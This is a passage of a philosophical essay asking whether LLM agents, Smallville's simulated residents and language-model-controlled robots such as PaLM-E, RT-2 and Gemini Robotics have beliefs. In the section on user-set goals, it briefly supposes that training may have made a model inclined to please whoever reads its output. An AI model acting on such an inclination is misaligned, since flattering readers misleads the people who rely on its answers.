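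It is less clear that a model gains the full concept of blue. Chalmers thinks it might if it can have visual experiences, but he is puzzled that image files should make such a difference when the model processes them so much like text. He tentatively prefers the view that a text-only model might also have sensory representations when it processes a picture spelled out in text. He also allows that neither kind of model may have them, or that only models with image input do, because images play a different role in those models.

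Adding perception turns a state into a belief only if perception was the only thing missing. The state that represents the cup at the edge may lead to the same sentences whether it came from a photograph or from a user's description. In that case, a dispositionalist who doubted that a text-only model believed the description has no new behavior to consider. Davidson and Shanahan have more reason to reconsider because they wanted contact with things as well as words, although Shanahan also wanted the model to be able to go and look.

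## Agents with tools: whether acting on computers supplies what text lacked

An agent can check things for itself, as long as they are on a computer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that assembles the text the model receives, runs any commands the model writes, and adds the results to the text.

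### A file that is not there

Suppose a user asks an agent what the household spent on heating last winter, and mentions that the figures are in a file called budget.csv. The loop might go like this:

1. The harness sends the model a text that contains the request and a description of the available tools.
2. The model writes that it will add up the heating column, followed by a command to open budget.csv.
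3. The harness runs the command. No such file exists, so the computer returns an error, and the harness adds the error to the end of the text.
4. The model processes the longer text. It writes that the file may have another name, followed by a command to list the folder.
5. The list includes budget_2026_final.csv. The model writes a command to open that file, receives the figures and writes an answer. Because this output contains no command, the harness stops the loop and shows the answer to the user.

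Let *c*ₖ be the text that the model has before step *k*, *a*ₖ what it writes, and *o*ₖ the result that comes back. The next text joins all three:

$$c_{k+1} = c_k + a_k + o_k.$$

The text the model writes depends only on *c*ₖ, while the result depends on both the command and what is on the computer. The model receives information from the computer only through *o*ₖ.

The first command is what we would expect from someone who believed the user and thought the file was there. It resembles the jay digging for worms that somebody had removed. But as with the umbrella, the action has other possible explanations. Programmers sometimes try to open a file just to find out whether it exists. The remark about adding up the heating column counts against that explanation, and so would a second run in which the user mentioned the new name and the model went straight to the right file.

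A chatbot can also write that it was mistaken about a museum, but only after a user has told it so. The agent found out that the file was missing without anyone having to know this first. It also chose a check that would settle the matter, which a model watching videos of cups cannot do. With an agent, we can also compare what it says with what it does. If it reports that its program works and then keeps looking for the fault, we have a reason to doubt the report, much as we doubt the man who argues for equality and is surprised in the meeting.

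### What each addition gives Shanahan

Shanahan denied that the chatbot that named Burundi had beliefs, because it could not update them on evidence from the world we share. He thinks talk of belief becomes more apt as engineers build the model into a larger system, and each addition addresses a different part of his objection.

A system with access to Wikipedia or a similar source can look for evidence outside itself, check its words against it, and change its answer. But an encyclopedia also consists of words, so this access mostly supplies the agreement with other speakers that Shanahan found missing. The system can use it to settle a question about Burundi, but not one about the pot in somebody's kitchen.

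Images make it possible to check a model's words against something other than words. But Shanahan worried that a model may write "dog" because the picture shows a kennel, which usually appears in pictures with dogs. He thought that saying a system has beliefs would be less problematic if it made guesses about an image, checked them, and was then retrained to avoid its mistakes.

A body would let the system settle a disagreement by looking at the same object as another speaker, which comes closest to what Davidson wanted. But Shanahan points out that the network would still have learned its language from text, rather than by talking to people while doing things with them. Adding equipment to a finished model can't change how it learned, so it can't answer that part of the complaint.

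The agent with the budget doesn't fit neatly into this series. It can inspect a file, change it and inspect it again, so it has two-way contact with files, as we do with pots. But its contact with the heating is no better than a chatbot's, so if whoever typed the figures left out January, the agent will probably never find out.

### Beliefs kept in a memory file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some agents already have beliefs and desires on most theories of belief and desire. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is an agent with a written backstory and a "memory stream", a file of English sentences recording what has happened to it. The network scores the memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. It draws general conclusions from these and then writes a plan for the day. The harness stores the conclusions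 and plans in the same file, and a resident can revise its plan in response to new events.

One resident's backstory included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. The resident went round inviting everyone in town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into the plans. These conversations would have little in common without the goal of a party.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a resident believes something if a sentence saying so is in its memory stream, and desires something if the file contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". They then go through the theories:

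| Theory | What it requires | Do the residents have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism that leaves out experience | Dispositions to act and to enter other mental states | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behavior that beliefs and desires make sense of | Yes |
| Fodor's representationalism | States that can be true or false, cause behavior, and mostly interact as common sense expects | Yes |
| Lewis's functionalism | States that fit everyday truisms about belief and desire | Yes |
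| Dispositionalism that includes experience | Dispositions to have conscious experiences as well | Partly, if they experience nothing |
| Psychofunctionalism | States that work as scientific psychology finds that human beliefs work | Perhaps not |

The fifth theory is Schwitzgebel's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could know they had beliefs without being sure they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could reply that we would be confident of their beliefs only because we assumed they were conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also mention the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to enjoy it. On that theory, which is close to Strawson's, residents who felt nothing would have no desires.

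The case from representationalism looks the easiest, since anyone can open a resident's file and read the representations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the residents' language of thought is English. But a sentence in the file has no effect until the network processes it. If the file records that the café is full, the resident will go elsewhere only because the network responds suitably to "full". The file doesn't explain what "full" means, and the network would have to process any explanation that was added. So the file can't contain everything the resident believes. What the resident takes for granted about cafés, chairs and crowds must be in the network's weights, if it is anywhere, so the agent depends on the same doubtful states as the chatbot.

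Still, when a Smallville resident's file records that a café is full, that sentence can change where the resident goes, whom it meets and what it plans for the next day, whereas the same statement from a chatbot may have no effect on anything else the chatbot does. Starzak and Newen require information that can combine freely with different desires. The stored sentence comes much closer to meeting that requirement than Othello-GPT's representation of the board, which served only to predict the next move.

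### Three complications, checked against the agents of late 2026

Goldstein and Levinstein find the newer coding agents impressive. These agents divide a large job into parts, write a plan in bullet points, follow it, run tests and try something else when a test fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein list three features of the agents that make it harder to credit them with beliefs and desires.

#### The user sets the goal

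An agent still works largely on whatever its user asks for, so its apparent desires may be no more than the user's instructions. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Patrick Butlin that separates agency from desire. On Butlin's view, a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps, and many language agents arguably meet this condition. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning, but designers specify the goals of most language agents.

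An accountant also works toward goals that her clients set. She has her own reasons for doing so, such as her salary, and it isn't clear that an agent has anything comparable. But an agent does arrive at many smaller goals by itself, as the agent with the budget did when it listed the folder without being asked.

This complication threatens desire more than belief, and it helps anyone studying belief. We couldn't tell what the woman with the umbrella believed because we didn't know what she wanted, but an agent's user has written down most of what the agent is supposed to achieve. An experimenter can even cancel part of the task halfway through and see whether the agent drops the steps that served only that part, a rough counterpart of putting a rat off its food. The experimenter still can't be sure that the written goal is the only one guiding the agent, because training may also have made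 the model inclined to please whoever reads its output.

#### The agent forgets

Some agents now keep memories between sessions, so Goldstein and Levinstein's description of current agents as starting each session with a blank slate no longer holds in general. They infer from it that agents never build up a lasting set of beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues treat memory as a standard part of an agent, and describe harnesses that store facts and logs of past interactions and retrieve them when relevant. The simulated residents of Smallville already had a file like this in 2023. Van Duijn and colleagues compare such storage with the notebook in Clark and Chalmers's argument, which can serve as memory for someone who reliably consults it.

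The model doesn't start each session entirely blank, either, because every session starts with the same weights, which keep whatever information about Madrid they contain. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest elsewhere in the same paper that a network's weights might hold its standing representations, while its activations hold the ones currently in use. People with severe amnesia also show that a believer need not keep what it learns, since a woman who can't remember this morning's conversation still believes that fire is hot.

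Anyone with access to an agent's memory file can edit it. Suppose someone changes a line to say that a client is based in Oslo, and at the next session the agent books a flight there. If belief just means having the sentence on file and acting on it, the agent has acquired a belief without any evidence. That may be acceptable, since a blow to the head could conceivably do the same to a person. It matters more how the agent responds when it then opens a letter giving the client's address in Lisbon. If it compares the two and corrects the file, it is treating the line as something that could be wrong.

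#### The dispositions are shallow

In an earlier paper, Millière argues that the usual training gives models tendencies that vary with the prompt, but no real capacity to deliberate about what they ought to do. On this view, an agent's behavior results from its initial and later training and from the developer's and user's instructions, with nothing to rank these influences.

The tasks that agents can complete keep getting longer, which one would not expect if agents had only a loose collection of tendencies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes it as the time that people, rather than the agent, need for software tasks that an AI completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the length of the tasks that the best models could complete doubled every four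 months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities of public models are still growing fast and are getting harder to measure.

The exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalyzed METR's method and found that the growth rate hardly changed under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 10 hours might really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Fithian adds that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was a much smaller step for the models than going from 30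 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

To complete a programming task that would take a person several hours, an agent has to act consistently on many details, such as what each file does and which repairs have already failed. Success is good evidence against instability within a task. But the agent can succeed without a lasting belief about every detail, because it can reopen a file whenever it needs to.

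The agents do less well on tasks where they can't check their success by running something. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures show limited judgment, but they don't rule out belief, since people with poor judgment have beliefs too. They do suggest that some of the agents' steadiness on long tasks comes from correcting their mistakes using feedback from the computer.

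These results also don't show that an agent behaves the same way from one task to the next, the issue Millière raised, though he was mainly concerned with values. Different instructions might make an agent more cautious or polite, and it could still treat the same file as missing. An experimenter could test this by giving the agent one job in twenty different wordings. If it looked in the right folder each time, its information about the folder would be stable even if its caution or politeness varied.

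### If someone fakes the tools

A skeptic may say that tools change nothing because their results reach the model as more text, and van Duijn and colleagues make a version of this point. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "delete", but mostly as text added to its input. The feedback changes the network's weights only if engineers later train the network on records of such tasks. They know of no study that has tested whether acting in this way changes how a network represents word meanings.

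When an agent tries to open a missing file, the error message appears because the file is missing, and would not have appeared otherwise. This dependence on the file is what matters. The text format alone can't be the problem, since everything we see reaches the brain as nerve impulses, and a pilot in fog flies by numbers on a dial.

So suppose an engineer secretly breaks this connection by replacing the computer with a program that generates fake results. The error, the folder and the heating bills are all made up, and there is no budget. If the program happens to produce exactly what the real computer would have returned, every *o*ₖ is the same as before, so every *c*ₖ is too. If the random choice of tokens also turns out the same, every number in the network is the same, and nothing inside the model distinguishes the two cases.

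This doesn't show that the agent with real tools has no beliefs about files. A man who wanders onto a film set may be in the same state as a man outside a real bank, and both believe they are looking at a bank, though the man on the set is wrong. Similarly, if an agent has been working with real files and the engineer then switches the tools, it is natural to say that the agent's states are still about files and that it is now mistaken.

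The answer may change if the tools have always been fake, even during training. Putnam argued that if a brain had spent its whole existence in a vat, with a computer feeding it experiences, its word "tree" would not refer to trees, because no tree had ever had anything to do with its use of the word. By the same reasoning, an agent brought up on fakes might have states about whatever in the faking program produces the results. (Its word "file" would still have come from people who use real files, so it could inherit their meaning, if words can be inherited in that way.)

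A good enough imitation of a file is itself a file, though, unlike an imitation of rain, which leaves the ground dry even when it is perfect. If the program makes up each answer without keeping a record, an agent can detect this by saving a random number and reading it back an hour later. To pass this test, the program has to store what the agent saves, return it under the right name, and stop returning it once the agent has deleted it, and a program that does all this is storing files.

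The heating bills are different, because careful storage cannot make it true that the household spent 900 dollars. The same distinction applies to Smallville. If its residents have beliefs, many are true beliefs about a simulated town, but a belief that real people were coming to the party would be false however smoothly the simulation ran.

The tools an agent has today are therefore only part of what makes its states about anything. Millière and Buckner report a view on which the network's history matters most. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a network's states can be about the world if training selected them for representing it correctly, for instance when human raters marked down false answers. On this view, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient, but practice with real tools could matter a good deal if it happened during training. If engineers reward a network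 only when its programs actually run, they favor states that track what is really on the computer. Those states would still be about files even if someone later faked the files.

### One network, with tools and without

An engineer can take the network out of an agent and run it as a plain chatbot without changing its weights. If the agent believed that the budget was in the folder, there seem to be two possibilities. The network may be able to have such beliefs without the tools, which only let us see them. Or the network may believe nothing in either setting, and the believer is the whole system of network, harness, files and tools.

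The first possibility resembles the case of the man with ALS, whose speller gave him a way to express what he already thought. The comparison was weak for a language model given a body, since a network would need long training before it could control one. It is stronger for a model given computer tools. The residents of Smallville ran on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Park and colleagues did not retrain it for life in the town but described the situation to it in English. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, used GPT-4, also without retraining. It wrote instructions for making new items and saved those that worked, so that it could use them as steps in harder projects.

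Strawson's rule that a trigger can't include turning a thing into an agent was meant to exclude changes as large as assembling a man from a heap of chemicals. Engineers describe adding a harness to a model as turning it into an agent, but if the model can use a search engine after reading one paragraph about how to call it, the change is more like telling the thief the combination of the safe. In that case, the rule doesn't block this comparison.

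The comparison with the man who used a speller is weaker for desires. He wanted a beer before he had the speller, but GPT-3.5 did not want to give a party until Park and colleagues wrote that goal into a backstory. They could have written in a different goal.

Shanahan prefers the second possibility. He argues that consulting an outside source gives the network no further access to the world, so only the system as a whole could meet his conditions. This fits how we talk about people. We say that a woman believes it is raining, not that her cortex does, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the network to a cortex. van Duijn and colleagues also point out that a system can have abilities that its network lacks. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once the harness added steps for explicit reasoning and checking.

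Smallville suggests that neither possibility is right about every belief. One network ran the whole town. After the first few invitations, some residents had the party in their memory streams and others did not. If the residents had beliefs, those beliefs differed, and the difference must have come from their memory streams, because they shared every weight. A belief about the party could therefore belong only to the network together with a particular memory stream. The assumption that guests like to know when a party starts was not specific to any resident's memory stream. If that was a belief, the network supplied it to every resident and would also supply it to a chatbot running on it.

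The parts of the harness then matter in different ways. Erasing a resident's file removes whatever the resident believed about the party, as a brain injury might. Taking away only the resident's power to walk around and talk is much more like paralysis, because the sentence about the party is still in the file and the resident would act on it again as soon as it could.

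## Robots run by language models

The residents of Smallville moved only within a simulated town. If the same language model had controlled a robot in a real café, a sentence in a memory file could have led the robot to move a real chair.

### From sentences to motors

PaLM-E, which researchers at Google and the Technical University of Berlin presented in March 2023, was a language model that also took pictures and robot sensor readings as input. It controlled the robot only by writing. When asked for the rice chips from the drawer, it wrote steps such as going to the drawers and opening the top one. Smaller networks, trained on recorded movements, turned each step into motion. PaLM-E then received a new picture, so if a person put the chips back, it could plan to take them out again.

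RT-2, which Google presented that July, wrote the movements as well. Its engineers divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and gave each step a number. If *x* is the movement and the range runs from *a* to *b*, the number is

$$k = \left\lfloor 256\,\frac{x-a}{b-a} \right\rfloor.$$

Suppose the gripper can shift at most 5 cm left or right at a time. To shift it 2 cm to the right, the model writes 179, along with numbers for the other directions, the rotation and the grip. A program passes these numbers to the motors, and the camera supplies the next picture. The number 179 is text, just like a chatbot's output, and it moves the gripper only because engineers have connected the model's output to the motors.

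Text gave RT-2 general information, captioned pictures connected words to how things look, and recordings that 13 robots made over 17 months connected words and appearances to movement. In unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for a predecessor that had not learned from web text and pictures.

Google's later robots use models built on Gemini. One model, introduced in March 2025, could control a robot by writing code and succeeded two to three times as often as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A version from that September could write out its reasoning in ordinary language before the robot moved, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

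Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a system with two main parts. A planning model monitors the room, talks to people and tracks a task's progress. A movement model turns images and instructions into motor commands. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up the can and carried it over. The announcement does not specify the training data for each part, so we can't tell how much of the system's ability came from text.

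These are some of the success rates Google reported in 2026. The July figures come from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The November figures come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) and, for the car factories, Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

| Task | Model | Success |
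|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb, with a five-fingered hand | Gemini Robotics 2 (July) | 92% |
| Screwing one in, with the same hand | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% |
| Precise insertion, with a two-fingered gripper | Gemini Robotics 2 | 90% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | Gemini Robotics 2.5 (November) | 93%, up from 0% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75%, up from 29% |
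| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52%, up from 0% |
| Sorting metal brackets in two Mercedes-Benz factories | Gemini Robotics 2.5 with a planning model | 96% |

The factory figure is hard to judge because Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made or how long they worked, as 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. Twenty-four successes in 25 attempts would give the same percentage as 960 in 1,000.

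### The pills in the second drawer

These tasks last minutes at most, and Schwitzgebel's example needs a robot that remembers for longer than that. We would ordinarily say that a nursing robot knows a client's pills are in the second drawer on the left. Somebody moves them while the robot is away. At pill time it rolls to the old drawer and announces, "The pills are supposed to be here; did somebody move them?" It then searches or calls for help, or at the very least doesn't hold out an empty hand to the client.

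The first half of this example is a false-belief case, like that of the jays that dug for worms someone had removed. But the jays could not say what they were looking for, and a chatbot can say where the pills are but can't go and look. The single supposition that the robot takes the pills to be in the second drawer explains its route, its remark and the search that follows.

A skeptic could offer two explanations instead. Perhaps the robot has a fixed route to that drawer and a stock sentence for empty drawers. A nurse could test this by giving it information in one form and looking for the effect in the other. She tells it in the corridor that the pills are now in the kitchen, and sees whether it rolls to the kitchen. Another day she moves them in front of its camera without a word, and asks it where they are. If there are eight possible places and she picks one at random each time, a fixed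 route or a stock sentence would match her choice in four trials running with a probability of only

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{4096}.$$

A robot built like Apollo 2 could plausibly pass. Its planning model both talks to people and instructs the movement model, so any information it holds about the pills can affect both what the robot says and where it goes. The movement model may not need information about the pills until they are in view.

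A robot that both speaks and moves is also easier to interpret. When the robot says "here" with the drawer open, the nurse can see which drawer it means. The nurse can also hear the word "pills" when there are pills in front of them both, whereas Davidson's interpreter had only a chatbot's text.

A machine doesn't have a belief just because one internal state explains both what it does and what it says. A vending machine turns its coil, detects that no chocolate has dropped and displays "sold out". One internal state explains the movement and the message, but it affects nothing else the machine does. The nursing robot is a better candidate if it can use the same information to warn the client of a delay, work out who had the key, and leave the second drawer off the list when someone asks it to tidy away medicines.

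#### When the hand goes to the wrong thing

A robot's words and movements sometimes don't match. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) sorts 611 attempts by robot models according to what happened. In 159 the robot failed to grasp the object, and in 157 it went for the wrong one. The paper used these attempts to test how well other models classify failures, so the proportions may not be typical. If the nursing robot announces that it is fetching aspirin and drops the bottle, its hand is clumsy. If it brings vitamins, it may have mistaken one bottle for the other, or its planning model may have identified the aspirin correctly while its movement model reached for the wrong bottle. In the last case it would be misleading to ask what "the robot" believed about the bottle.

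The same data contain a more ordinary kind of error. Gemini 3.1, one of the models that classified the attempts, labeled 74 of the 159 failed grasps as successes. A nursing robot that relied on this model might drop the pills, tell the nurse it had delivered them and roll on to the next room. Its words and movements would both fit the mistaken view that the pills had been delivered. That looks like a false belief, and it gives us no reason to say that the robot has no beliefs.

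Schwitzgebel says such a robot clearly has belief*, whether or not it is conscious, and he expects people to drop the asterisk. He thinks they will say that a delivery robot thinks a sidewalk is closed, and will come to regard whether it "really" does as a philosopher's quibble. He may be right about how people will talk, but if the word "belief" changes its meaning, as he expects, their talk won't show that the robot has what we now call belief.

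### Bodies that need something

Giving a language model a robot body would not satisfy enactivists, who think that a mind arises from a living body's interaction with its surroundings. In *Mind in Life* (2007), Evan Thompson developed an example from Francisco Varela about bacteria that swim toward sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it to keep replacing its own parts and stay alive. If the bacterium swims toward something similar that can't feed it, that is bad for the bacterium itself, whatever anybody else thinks.

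When the nursing robot finds the drawer empty, it is the client who is worse off. If the robot's battery runs flat, someone can charge it a month later and it will carry on, but a rat that has starved to death can't be revived. The philosopher John Haugeland made a related complaint in 1979, that computers don't give a damn.

An enactivist can turn this into an argument about belief. Beliefs can be mistaken, and a mistake requires a standard. A clock that runs slow is wrong only by our standard, and a robot's standards likewise come from its makers and users. A living thing has standards of its own because it has to keep itself alive. So only living things can be mistaken in the way that believers are.

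According to this argument, Apollo 2 is no closer to having beliefs than a chatbot is, while the man with ALS, who could not move at all, fully meets the requirement. Anyone who hopes to ground a language model by giving it cameras and hands therefore needs a different argument.

The weak point is the step from having needs to being right or wrong. Imagine a dying woman who no longer cares what happens to her. She hears a branch tapping at the window and takes it for rain. Her belief is false because it isn't raining. Her body is still working to keep her alive, as an enactivist can reply, but its needs have no bearing on whether she is right about the tapping.

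Perhaps a creature must have needs for its states to have any content at all. Some theories trace content to a history of selection. On one of these, certain states in a toad represent small, dark, moving things because such states helped toads catch flies. Training may play the same role for a network, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training also gives the network a goal and determines what counts as pursuing it normally or abnormally. An enactivist will object that the engineers chose that goal. But shepherds chose which sheepdogs to breed, and the dog's beliefs about where the sheep are don't belong to the shepherd. The dog also gets hungry, but its hunger doesn't make its beliefs about the sheep correct.

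Engineers might one day build a robot with needs. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that robots could be made of soft, easily damaged materials, so that they would have to regulate themselves as living bodies do. Suppose such a robot and an ordinary one both go to the second drawer for the pills, ask who moved them and search the kitchen. It would be strange to say that only the fragile robot had believed the pills were in the drawer. The fragile robot might have more to lose, which could well affect how we ought to treat it.

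So the demand that a robot have needs looks more like a demand that it care. If caring means that failure feels bad, then the robot must be conscious, which Schwitzgebel also requires, for reasons unrelated to staying alive. An enactivist could still insist that only a creature with a living body to maintain can feel anything. That may be true, but it would matter for belief only if belief requires feeling, and most of the theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reviewed don't require it.

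### How far text gets a hand

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that computers lacked the practical know-how people have from living in a body. If text can't supply this know-how, a model trained on text should have to learn to control a robot arm almost from scratch. But Chalmers reports that adapting what such models have learned to the control of a body is surprisingly easy and takes only brief training. He suggests that text already gives them much of the background Dreyfus had in mind, and that knowing facts and knowing how to do things are closely linked in these networks.

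Chalmers names no study at that point, but PaLM-E is a fair example. In one version, its engineers left the language model unchanged and trained only the parts that converted pictures and sensor readings into embeddings. This version could still plan for a robot, though sometimes poorly. Evidently, the network had learned about drawers from text in a form that a robot could use.

RT-2 supports him less well. Its training was hardly brief, since it used 17 months of recordings, and its starting network had learned from pictures as well as text. Parada reports that a version of Gemini Robotics can adapt to a new two-armed body in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. But that model could already control other robots, so its quick adaptation doesn't show that a model could learn to control a robot from scratch that quickly.

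General-purpose models without this preparation can fail badly at simple movements. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports ten attempts to plug in a charger in simulation, none of them successful. Three models, including Gemini 4 Argon, all finished with the plug at an acceptable angle but 15.94 cm from its target, when the limit was half a centimeter. The identical distances suggest that these models may never have moved the plug.

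These results fit together if text is a good source for what to do but a poor one for how to do it. A model can learn from text that bulbs screw in clockwise, but Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in screwing one in only 36% of the time. Its hand lacked a feel for the thread. Most beliefs that philosophers discuss, such as the belief that the pills are in the drawer, belong with knowing what to do. This evidence suggests that a body adds a lot to a model's skill, but less than defenders of embodiment expect to the general information that beliefs draw on.

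Easy transfer shows that text preserves much of what people learn by handling objects, but it doesn't show that bodies are unnecessary. People with hands wrote the text, and a model that learns from it that wet cups slip is relying on their experience of dropping them. Easy transfer also can't show that a network's states were already about cups before anyone connected it to a camera and an arm, since a defender of embodiment may think the connection gives those states that content.

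The earlier contrast between language models and the paralyzed man, whose nerves needed only repair, is less sharp for a model that plans a robot's actions. Such a model may need little new training to choose the right drawer, so lacking a robot is partly like having an ability that is blocked. A model that controls the robot's movements has to learn to turn a screw, which is more like acquiring a new ability.

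Developers can already use the planning model from Gemini Robotics 2 without a robot, through Google's AI Studio. If a developer shows it a photograph of the open drawer and asks where the pills are, it may well give the same answer it would have given when controlling a robot. If somebody then moves the pills, the robot will detect the change when it next goes to fetch them, while the model in the browser will keep giving the old answer until someone sends it another photograph.
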